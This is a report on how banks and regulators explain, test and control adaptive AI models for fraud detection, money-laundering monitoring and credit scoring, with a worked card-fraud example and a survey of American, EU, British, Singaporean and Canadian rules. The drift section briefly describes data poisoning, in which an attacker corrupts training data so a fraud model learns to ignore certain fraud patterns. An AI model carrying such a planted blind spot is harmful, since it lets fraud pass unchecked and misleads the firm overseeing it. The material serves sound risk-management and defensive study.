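# Explaining and testing adaptive AI models before they take control in regulated finance

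## Adaptive models in regulated finance and the case for testing them before they act

An adaptive model is learned from data, and its behaviour changes as its owner retrains or updates it after launch. Banks, insurers and payment firms use such models to look for money laundering, stop fraud and keep financial risks within limits. These firms work under licence, and a wrong decision can freeze a customer's money or lose the firm money. Many supervisors and researchers therefore think a firm should be able to explain an adaptive model, test it away from real customers and control its updates before letting it act on its own. Others doubt that explanation should be given so much weight.

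### Three jobs, and how much of each a model does

Compliance work consists of the checks that the law requires a firm to make on its customers and their transactions. To detect money laundering, a bank searches transfers for signs that someone is disguising the origin of criminal money, investigates what it finds and reports its suspicions to the authorities. Fraud detection must be faster, because the bank has to approve or decline a card payment while the customer waits. Risk limits restrict how much a firm may put at risk or lose, for example by capping a trading desk's position or the firm's lending to one borrower. A model may estimate the risk that counts against a limit, propose a new limit, or trade within the existing one.

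The older tool for flagging suspicious transactions is a fixed rule written by a person, such as one that raises an alert when a customer pays in more than £10,000 in cash in a week. Such a rule is easy to understand, but a customer who finds out about it can avoid the alert by paying in £9,900. A learned model instead fits a formula to past records and uses it to score new cases on many features at once, so nobody writes down the conditions for an alert. *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, a 2024 paper by Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes tools that flag money moving rapidly between accounts or transactions far from the expected pattern. The paper reports that these tools are getting better at finding mule accounts (accounts through which criminals pass stolen money) and organised groups that exploit the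 weak points of rules.

They also cite HSBC's estimate that its AI tool identifies two to four times as much suspicious activity as its previous system while raising 60% fewer alerts. Together, these figures imply five to ten times as many suspicious cases per alert. But they are the bank's own figures, and suspicious activity is not necessarily criminal. A bank often never learns whether a customer it reported was laundering money, whereas it usually learns about card fraud because the cardholder complains.

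How much a model's mistake matters depends on what the firm lets the model do. A model advises when it gives a score to an analyst who makes the decision. It decides when its score determines the outcome, and it acts when software carries out that decision, for instance by blocking a payment. A human in the loop approves each action beforehand, while a human on the loop watches and can step in.

The latest British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct. Part of the survey covered agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that take actions through tools as well as producing text. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms completed the full survey. Agents supported decisions at 80%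 of them, executed actions within predefined rules at 46%, and had conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions, at 22%. Only 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. The article also cautions that the survey's sample was small and that firms reported on themselves.

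Conventional automation, such as a fraud model that declines payments, is not agentic in this sense and is much more common than agents. In the regulators' 2024 survey, which covered all kinds of AI use, 55% of uses involved some degree of automated decision-making and 2% involved fully autonomous decision-making, as The Stack reported in *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. (That survey counted uses and the 2026 figures count firms, so the matching 2% can't show whether there is a trend.) *The Mills Review* (2026), from the FCA, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

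### A million card payments

An invented example shows what is at stake in that move. A bank handles one million card payments a month, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are fraudulent. Its fraud model has a recall of 90%, recall being the share of frauds that the model catches. Its false positive rate, the share of honest payments that it wrongly flags, is 0.5%. A month's results then look like this:

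| | Model flags | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest payments | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| All payments | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 5,895 alerts, 900 are fraud. The model's precision, the share of alerts that are fraud, is therefore about 15%, and between five and six honest payments set off an alert for every fraud caught. People who hear "90% recall" and "0.5% false positives" seldom expect this. The reason is that the small rate applies to 999,000 payments and the large one to only 1,000. In general,

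precision = (recall × fraud rate) ÷ (recall × fraud rate + false positive rate × honest share),

which here comes to 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.004995), or 0.153. The formula also shows where improvement would pay. If the model caught every single fraud, precision would rise only to about 17%. If it kept its 90% recall and halved its false positive rate, precision would reach about 26%. And in a month when fraud stood at 1% of payments, the same model with the same two rates would have a precision of about 65%, so a swing in precision need not mean that the model has changed at all.

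Accuracy, the share of all payments that the model classifies correctly, is close to useless here. The model classifies 994,905 payments correctly, an accuracy of 99.49%. Passing every payment would catch no fraud but get 999,000 right, an accuracy of 99.9%. This happens because honest payments make up nearly all of the total and accuracy gives a missed fraud and a false alarm equal weight, though in finance the two are rarely equally bad. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of research on trustworthy AI in the sector, lists unequal error costs among the practical constraints that general surveys of attacks on machine learning usually fail to capture.

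The bank can trade one error for the other by changing the score at which the model raises an alert. Suppose a lower threshold brings recall to 95% and the false positive rate to 1%. The bank catches 50 more frauds and raises 4,995 more false alerts, about 100 for each extra fraud. The change is worthwhile only if a missed fraud does more than 100 times as much harm as a false alert. That depends a good deal on what the bank does after an alert. A text message asking the customer to confirm a purchase does almost no harm, but a frozen account may leave someone unable to pay the rent.

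This is also why the step from advising to acting matters. When the model only advises, analysts review its 5,895 alerts, which takes about 980 hours a month at ten minutes each. If the model acts on the alerts itself, the bank saves those hours but turns away 4,995 honest payments without anyone checking them first.

### The argument for explanation, testing and controlled updates

Model risk is the industry's term for the chance of loss or harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. In the card example, it falls on the victims of the 100 missed frauds (or the bank, where it refunds them) and the customers behind the 4,995 false alerts. An analyst who reads each alert can correct some of the mistakes before they do harm. When a model acts alone, no analyst is there to catch its mistakes, so the firm needs grounds for confidence in the model before it acts.

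Reading a deep neural network is a poor way to explain its results. A linear regression adds up weighted inputs, so it shows how each input moves the result. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers in which thousands of parameters interact. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) conclude that nobody can definitively attribute such a network's output to particular combinations of inputs. They say this concerns supervisors because a firm cannot critically assess results that it can neither understand nor reproduce. An insurer may underprice its risks without noticing, and unlawful discrimination against some customers becomes harder to detect. They add that a supervisor is unlikely to trust results that it cannot understand.

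Some practitioners consider explainability a settled requirement. In interviews for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), a consultant who certifies AI systems said of financial services that "you would just not get the approval if there [were] no explainability". This is good evidence of what practitioners expect, but it does not show that the explanations make anyone safer, and legal requirements vary by use and country.

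The conditions in which the model works also keep changing, partly because criminals respond to the model. Drift is a change over time in the data, or in how the data relate to the outcome, that can make a model worse. Kurshan, Shen and Chen (2020), in *Towards Self-Regulating AI*, reported that tactics in person-to-person payment fraud could change in a matter of days, while firms, in their approval procedures, expected fraud models to assume nearly static patterns. They also reported that most of the sector's AI models had serious accuracy and reliability problems during the first year of the pandemic, when they were writing. Attackers can also target the model itself. Saha, Rani and Shukla (2025), in *Generative AI in Financial Institution*, describe data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that a fraud model learns to ignore certain fraudulent patterns.

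Advocates of caution conclude that approval should depend on whether adaptive models can be explained, have been tested beforehand and are updated in a controlled way, because errors are costly, the models' reasoning is opaque and their environment keeps changing.

A model's output can be explained by the model's own structure or by a separate method. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. In a decision tree, for example, an analyst can trace the if-then branches from a payment's details to the verdict. A post hoc explanation is an account of a complex model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. One such method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the result, such as that the bank would have granted the loan had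 the applicant's income been £45,000. Because a post hoc explanation is calculated separately from the output, it can be wrong about what the model did. Either an interpretable model or a post hoc explanation may supply a reason code, the short reason that a refused borrower receives.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings led there. They note that the US standards body NIST reverses the two definitions.

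Testing is part of validation, in which people independent enough to object check critically whether a model works as intended and where it fails. Much of the testing can happen in a sandbox, a word with two meanings. A test sandbox is an isolated technical environment in which a model can act without affecting real customers or markets. The bank could replay last month's million payments there and let the model decline any of them. A regulatory sandbox is a scheme run by an authority, in which firms try a product under its supervision, possibly on real customers. The FCA opened the world's first in 2016, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). Firms that qualified could test new products with temporary relief from certain compliance requirements. Britain now has a related scheme for AI, called AI Live Testing, in which the FCA and its technical partner, Advai, help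 firms including NatWest, Monzo and Santander to develop, assess and deploy their systems.

Between sandbox testing and full control, a firm can try shadow running, in which the model scores live cases and the firm records the outputs without acting on them. Firms also run champion-challenger tests, which compare the model in use (the champion) with the candidate (the challenger) on the same or similar cases. In the card example, the challenger would have to improve on 900 frauds caught and 4,995 false alerts over the same month.

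Controlled updating applies the same discipline after launch. Saha and colleagues call for extensive validation before any retrained model goes live. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), which proposes a governance design for groups of AI agents in finance, applies a similar routine to the policies that steer them. The firm tests each change offline, in a sandbox or by replay, and accepts it only with evidence, the owner's approval, checks that nothing else has broken, and a plan for reversing it.

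The main counterargument is that good measured outcomes and firm limits may protect people better than explanations do. A customer whose card works gains little from a different model that would have blocked the card and given reason codes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues generally want explanations, but they would consider admitting complex models that fall somewhat short of explainability standards if these perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. They would then want safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and circuit breakers, which halt a model automatically in extreme conditions. A bank could also set a hard limit, a fixed bound enforced by separate software that the learning model cannot change. For example, it could cap the number of payments the model may block in an hour, whatever the model's reasons. *The Mills Review* likewise backs the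 FCA's outcomes-based regulation and sees no need to rush into writing rules for AI.

### Continual learning as remedy and hazard

Continual learning means updating a model on new data while trying to keep what it learned before. If fraud tactics change within days, a model that isn't updated gets worse, so updating it is the obvious remedy. But the updated model is no longer the one that the validators examined and the firm approved. Crisanto and colleagues list both risks in one table: models may predict unreliably without the most recent information, and rapid updates by AI systems may quickly make a firm's risk controls obsolete.

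Firms have usually resolved the conflict by keeping their models fixed. In 2020 Kurshan and colleagues described reviews that often took close to a year or longer, with the model typically locked throughout. If a committee recommended a significant change, the developers had to lock a new version and start again. These reviews were meant to reduce model risk, but they added to it because the model became outdated in the meantime. This did the most damage in fraud detection.

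Letting a model update without review also carries risks, which can be hard to see in its overall accuracy. Suppose a routine retraining of the card model leaves recall at 90% but raises the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.7%. Accuracy falls from 99.49% to 99.29%, which few people would notice on a dashboard, but the bank now flags 1,998 more honest payments every month using a model no one has approved. Requiring a new review of every changed model would catch this, provided the firm knew what counted as a change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that existing requirements leave this unclear for AI models, some of which update automatically as new data arrive. A bank that retrains its fraud model every week might need 52 reviews a year or none, depending on how the requirements are interpreted.

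## Finding which rules apply and what evidence they ask for

Before a bank can work out how many reviews its weekly retraining requires, it must find out which rules apply to the model. No jurisdiction discussed here has a single law on adaptive models in finance. The rules that apply depend on what the firm uses the model for, where the firm and its customers are, and, in the United States, also on the kind of technology.

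Which rules apply to a model depends mostly on what it is used for. Suppose a bank trains similar models on its customers' transactions and uses one to score card payments for fraud, one to look for money laundering and one to score loan applicants. EU law treats only the loan model as high-risk AI. American law gives a refused borrower a right to specific reasons, but usually gives no such right to a shopper whose card payment is declined.

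The texts also differ in legal force. Statutes, regulations and court rulings bind a firm, and breaking them can lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Guidance describes what a supervisor regards as good practice, and a firm may depart from it if it can defend its choice. Supervisors write examiners' aids for their own inspectors, so these show what inspectors may ask about but place no duty on the firm. In the United States, the most detailed texts on validating models are guidance and examiners' aids.

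### American guidance on learned models

From 2011, large American banks organised their model checks around a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). SR 26-2 also replaces SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on applying model risk principles to systems that look for money laundering. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded a handbook booklet and the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the new guidance applies to every institution the FDIC supervises, but the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion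 in assets.

SR 26-2 defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules without such theories behind them. A rule that raises an alert whenever a customer deposits more than a set amount of cash is therefore not a model, but a learned score that replaces it normally is. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex", and the agencies do not explain how complex a method has to be, so a bank could argue that a very simple scorecard is not a model.

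How much checking a model needs depends largely on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output influences the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by the size of the portfolio affected. Purpose matters because the agencies generally see more risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. A fraud model that scores a million payments a month has high exposure, and a model that looks for money laundering serves a regulatory purpose, so a bank would struggle to classify either as immaterial. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than keep it on a list, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

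The agencies also want what they call effective challenge, which is critical analysis by objective experts with enough technical knowledge to find a model's faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. The agencies care more about how rigorous the review is than about where the reviewers sit in the organisation, so having a separate validation department is not enough to satisfy the guidance.

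Validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but the agencies allow exceptions, for example when there is an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned about them and choose suitable controls, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Fraud teams could often use this exception. If a new scam appeared on a Friday, the bank in the card example could switch on an unvalidated challenger that weekend, provided that it told the fraud team what nobody had checked and, say, capped the number of payments the model could block. The agencies do not define urgency or set a deadline for finishing the validation.

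SR 26-2 does not settle what "first use" means for a model that keeps changing. It lists the frequency and scope of model changes among the factors that affect when and how often a bank validates, and leaves the rest to the bank. A bank that retrains a model weekly can therefore choose any number of reviews that it can justify under its own policy.

Validation draws on several kinds of evidence. Developers test the model on cases held back from training and on cases from a later period, which gives an early indication of how it handles drift. Reviewers assess its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, data and assumptions suit its purpose. In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's outputs with what happened, and it keeps monitoring performance after launch. Outcomes analysis works better for card fraud than for money laundering, where the bank seldom learns whether a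 crime took place, so validating a money-laundering model has to rely more on evidence about its design.

Explanation plays a small part in the guidance. The agencies observe that evaluating a model's theory may be important for some models, while for others it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could therefore follow the guidance by comparing a neural network with a simpler model, without explaining any of the network's outputs. If a vendor keeps a model's code secret, the bank should still try to understand the model's design, data and performance.

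The guidance is not compulsory. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore has no grounds to criticise a bank simply for lacking effective challenge, but could act if a badly managed model put the bank in danger.

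The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the label matters less than it seems. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and it predicts that examiners will keep asking about testing and challenge. The prediction is plausible, but the finding concerned an agency's duty to submit its rules to Congress. It did not allow supervisors to enforce the letter's principles against banks.

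SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told a meeting in May that the guidance covers traditional models and basic AI applications, and that she expects other risk-management and governance practices to support the newer kinds. The American Banker piece argues that although the old framework did not suit language models, removing it without a replacement is dangerous. In April the OCC promised that the agencies would publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Four months later they had published neither the request nor a timeline for it, according to CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models Not Your AI Agents*, a blog post by a risk-management software vendor.

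### What examiners may ask about agents

Examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, without waiting for new guidance, as PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported, citing Reuters. In September the umbrella group of the state banking agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for state examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The OCC issued a federal counterpart on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), also called Bulletin 2026-54.

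The title is misleading because "superintelligence" usually means an AI far more capable than people. Since an executive order of autumn 2026, "Super Intelligence" has been the federal government's name for what it previously called artificial intelligence, and in the OCC's framework the term covers even an ordinary chatbot. The uses listed in the framework include fraud detection, payments and credit decisions. According to a footnote, however, the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because the principles of SR 26-2 already apply to the others. A conventional fraud score therefore falls mainly under SR 26-2, and a language-model agent that investigates the resulting alerts mainly under the OCC's framework.

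The OCC's framework has less force than even the non-binding guidance. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks still have good reason to read it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), because it offers insight into what examiners may consider.

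The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars. The right-hand column below draws on the law firm's summary and gives examples of evidence a bank could have ready.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | A record of its intended and excluded uses, the data and systems it may reach, and when a person must review or suspend it |
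| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | An assessment before launch and after each material change |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human approval or monitoring, data checks, limits on permissions |
| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | Named owners, an inventory, thresholds that send problems upwards |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and carry on | Tested arrangements for suspension, fallback and recovery |
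| Assurance | Whether the controls continue to work | Test results, documentation, internal audit, checks on vendors |

The OCC illustrates how a bank may sort systems into risk tiers by their potential consequences, how much agency the bank transfers to them and the degree of human oversight, rather than by their technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether an action is reversible, how sensitive the data are, how far the system's permissions extend and how explainable the system is.

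These tiers reflect the move from advising to acting better than materiality does. SR 26-2 has no separate factor for autonomy, so a fraud model that advises analysts and one that blocks the same payments by itself could be rated equally material. The second model would rank higher in the OCC's scheme because the bank has handed it the decision. It would rank even higher if it could also freeze accounts, because the potential consequences are worse.

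The classification then guides testing, whose range, rigour, frequency and independence may all depend on how material the use is. For more autonomous systems, a bank may also test how it would suspend the system and recover. Under the framework, a bank may adapt how often it validates a system, and how independent the validators are, to account for the system's rate of change or a vendor's continuous updates. Nearly all the suggestions are worded with "may" or "could". For example, a bank's board may set a risk appetite for AI, but the OCC explicitly says that a bank need not have a separate one.

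### American rules with legal force

The clearest legal duty to explain a model's decision in American finance comes from consumer credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to state its specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them, within 30 days of receiving the completed application. Citing internal policies or saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score does not satisfy the rule. The required reasons are the original reason codes, and the duty applies equally to a points table and a neural network.

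The official commentary on the regulation lightens the duty. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it lets a lender name a factor, such as length of residence, without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. Lenders may also select the reasons in more than one way, for example by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either those who only just passed or all applicants.

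The choice of comparison group can change the main reason given for a refusal. Suppose an applicant's income earns 10 points less than the average among people who barely passed, and their credit history earns 5 points less. Compared with the average for all applicants, the shortfalls are 12 points for income and 18 for credit history. The main reason for the refusal is income under the first method and credit history under the second. Both methods are lawful and use the same score, so a compliant reason code is not the only possible account of why the model refused.

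The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied the rule to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it argued that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that checking the closest box on the bureau's sample form is not enough if that box does not reflect the actual reason. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check a circular's status before relying on it. Circulars interpret the regulation but do not create duties, so the duty to give specific reasons remains even if the circulars are withdrawn.

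The closest thing to a legal duty to test an anti-money-laundering model before it acts is a state rule, Part 504 of the New York financial regulator's regulations. It has applied since 2017 to state-chartered banks, the New York branches of foreign banks, and money transmitters. It requires "end-to-end, pre- and post-implementation testing" of the transaction monitoring programme. Where relevant, the testing must cover how data reach the system, the logic that detects suspicious patterns, model validation, and the output. The firm must document its assumptions, parameters and thresholds, keep reviewing whether they are still relevant, and control and audit changes to the programme. Its board or a senior officer must certify compliance by 15 April each year.

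Part 504 was written for systems that use written scenarios, such as repeated cash payments just below a limit. A learned model has no list of scenarios, so a firm has to decide what to document instead. It could document the input features, the training period and the score that triggers an alert, and treat each retraining as a change under the rule. The federal Bank Secrecy Act is less specific, requiring banks to have an anti-money-laundering programme and to have it independently tested, but it does not specify how to validate the model within it.

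### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and its heaviest duties apply to systems it lists as high-risk. The list includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". It also includes AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not include a bank's monitoring for money laundering, but a monitoring model can become high-risk if the bank changes how the model is used, for example by feeding its scores into lending decisions.

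Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then on, the provider of a credit-scoring system (the firm that develops it, which may be the bank itself) must test it before launch against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Under Article 13, the system must be transparent enough for the firm using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This duty protects the bank's staff, for example when they buy a score from a vendor, but does not by itself give the borrower anything. Before launch, the provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the requirements. For credit scoring, the provider does this itself.

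Article 15 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after launch to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A credit model can create this kind of feedback loop because a lender only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them. If the model wrongly rejects a group of applicants, the lender never gets the repayment data that would correct the error.

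Article 43 settles the question that SR 26-2 leaves open. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. Suppose a lender's documentation provides for monthly retraining on the latest 24 months of loans, with the same inputs and algorithm, and for rejecting any version whose error exceeds a stated figure. The lender could then retrain every month without a new assessment. If it later added data from applicants' phones, that change would fall outside the plan, and the lender would have to determine whether it affected compliance or the system's purpose. The provision therefore mainly helps firms that can specify beforehand how their model will change.

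The Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, which firms can choose to join. Each member state must have at least one AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, a deadline the 2026 amendments moved from 2 August 2026. A firm that takes part can use the authority's exit report as evidence of conformity. If it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fines for infringements in the sandbox, but it remains liable for harm to others.

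Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system affects them significantly and, in their view, adversely. They can ask the firm for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this involves. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex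 formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement. It could be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, but the Court did not accept that this automatically justified withholding the information. A company that believes the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The authority or court may therefore check whether a lender's explanation matches its model.

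The ruling also matters beyond credit, because the GDPR provisions cover automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A bank that lets a model close someone's account may well be making such a decision. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, explicitly allows firms to use AI to check customers, but requires meaningful human intervention in decisions such as refusing or ending a customer relationship. The customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicion to the authorities.

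### Britain, Singapore and Canada

The main British text on model risk is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness. Since May 2024 it has applied to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It is guidance based on five principles, including independent validation. Its definition of a model is wider than the American one and allows qualitative outputs, so it could include language models. The PRA also asks firms to consider applying the relevant parts of SS1/23 to complex decision rules that materially affect the business. A large set of cash-deposit rules could therefore come under scrutiny in Britain without being covered by the American guidance.

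Under SS1/23, explainability is one factor a bank may consider when judging how complex a model is. A less explainable model can therefore attract closer validation, but the PRA does not require an explanation of each output. Under British data protection law, a firm that makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means must tell them about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention.

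The Monetary Authority of Singapore has gone further towards guidance specific to AI. From November 2025 to the end of January 2026, it consulted on guidelines for all financial institutions that would cover generative AI and agents as well as older models. It proposed that each firm keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Controls on explainability, testing, human oversight and changes would be proportionate to the rating. Firms would have 12 months to adapt once the guidelines were final. The authority's guidelines do not have the force of law, but it can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm's risk.

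Canada's federal supervisor published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Like SS1/23, it is guidance. It covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes machine learning. Quebec's privacy law provides the stronger right to an explanation. When a firm makes a decision about a person exclusively by automated means, that person can ask for the reasons and the principal factors and parameters behind it.

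### Where no rule demands an explanation or a sandbox

Fraud detection is the largest gap in the duty to explain. Under Regulation B, refusing to authorise a card transaction at the point of sale is generally not an "adverse action", so the bank owes the customer no statement of reasons. It would owe one if it refused the customer a higher credit limit. The federal Red Flags Rule requires banks and other creditors to run and update a programme for detecting identity theft, but not to explain individual alerts.

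European payment rules regulate fraud models by their results. Banks must monitor payments for fraud, and they may skip the extra identity check on an online card payment they judge low-risk if their overall fraud rate is low enough. The limit on fraud, as a share of the value of payments, is 0.13% for transactions up to €100, 0.06% up to €250 and 0.01% up to €500. A bank that uses this exemption must have its method, model and reported fraud rates audited every year. If its fraud rate exceeds the limit for one of these bands for two consecutive quarters, it must stop using the exemption for that band.

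In the card example, such a rule rewards the bank for lowering its threshold. Assume that all the payments are online and of equal value. At the higher threshold, the model misses 100 frauds among the 994,105 payments it passes, a rate of 0.0101%, so the bank narrowly fails to qualify for the €500 band. At the lower threshold, the model misses 50 among 989,060, or 0.005%, and the bank qualifies easily. The 4,995 additional honest payments that the model turns away do not count against the bank. A rule based on outcomes protects people only from the outcomes it measures, which is a reason to be cautious about accepting good results in place of an explanation.

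Anti-money-laundering law sometimes forbids a bank from explaining itself to a customer. An American bank that reports a customer's activity as suspicious may not tell the customer about the report, and Britain and the EU have similar bans on tipping off. But the bank must describe in the report what is suspicious. An investigator who receives only a score from a model therefore has to find the reasons elsewhere, and the most useful explanation is one that helps the investigator find them.

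The table compares the three uses in the United States and the EU. SR 26-2 can apply to learned models in all three uses, and Bulletin 2026-54 can apply to agents, but neither is binding.

| Use | Binding American rules | Binding EU rules | Explanation owed to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | Red Flags Rule | Payment rules on monitoring and fraud rates; fraud detection excepted from the high-risk entry for credit scoring | Usually none for a declined payment; the GDPR may apply to automated decisions with significant effects |
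| Money-laundering monitoring | Bank Secrecy Act; Part 504 in New York | Not listed as high-risk; new regulation from July 2027 | None about a report of suspicion; in the EU, a right covering some decisions on customers from July 2027 |
| Consumer credit | Regulation B | GDPR; high-risk duties under the AI Act from December 2027 | Specific principal reasons in the United States; meaningful information about automated decisions in the EU |

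None of these rules requires a firm to enter a regulatory sandbox, or to let a model act in a simulation before it acts on customers. Britain's AI Live Testing is also voluntary. Part 504 and the AI Act require testing before launch but largely leave the choice of test environment to the firm. The EU's rules on financial firms' IT resilience come closest to making a test sandbox compulsory. Since January 2025, they have required firms to keep development and testing separate from live systems, with justified exceptions. But they apply to software in general, and a bank could comply by running a fraud model on old payments in a separate environment, without finding out how criminals or customers would respond to the model's decisions.

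## Choosing a model and a method of explaining it

The rules mostly let banks choose what kind of model to build and how to explain it. A sensible choice starts with who will use the explanation, because different users want to know different things.

### Who needs an explanation

Suppose the bank's fraud model blocks a payment. Four people may ask for an explanation:

| Person | Question | Useful explanation |
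|---|---|---|
| Validator | Does the model rely on sensible patterns, and where does it fail? | How each feature affects the score across all payments |
| Fraud analyst | Is this alert worth pursuing? | The few features that raised this payment's score |
| Customer | Why did the bank block my payment, and what can I do about it? | One or two true reasons in ordinary language |
| Examiner | Can the bank account for the decision, and does it control the model? | A record of the model version, inputs, score and reasons, with evidence of how the bank checked them |

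Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which describe how a model behaves in general, from local explanations, which describe a single output. They expect developers, validators and regulators to care more about global explanations, and customers about local ones. A fraud analyst also needs a local explanation and can handle more technical detail than a customer, but has little time to read it. One interviewee for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* said financial crime investigators had to clear their cases in one to three days.

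An audience may not understand even a correct explanation. Another interviewee, a developer at a bank, showed SHAP plots of a credit model to a business team that was used to regression coefficients. The team could not understand the plots, so the developer had to sort the features by hand into those with a linear, an inverse or a complex effect.

Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, describe a card-fraud model at a European retail bank that scores about 4.2 million transactions a day. It has 200 milliseconds to calculate the features, score the payment and produce any explanation. They also consider the engineers, who may need to find out why the model keeps flagging honest payments at one type of shop. They conclude that no single explanation method suits everyone, but this is a reasoned judgement and not a measurement, because they assigned the scores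 behind it themselves on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Models that a person can follow

The traditional interpretable model in lending is logistic regression. It adds up weighted features to obtain the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the odds of default by e to the power of its coefficient, whatever the values of the other features. If a missed payment in the past year has a coefficient of 0.69, for example, it doubles the odds. An applicant with odds of 1 to 19 (a 5% chance) would then have odds of 2 to 19 (9.5%). A scorecard converts these coefficients into points that a loan officer can add up by hand.

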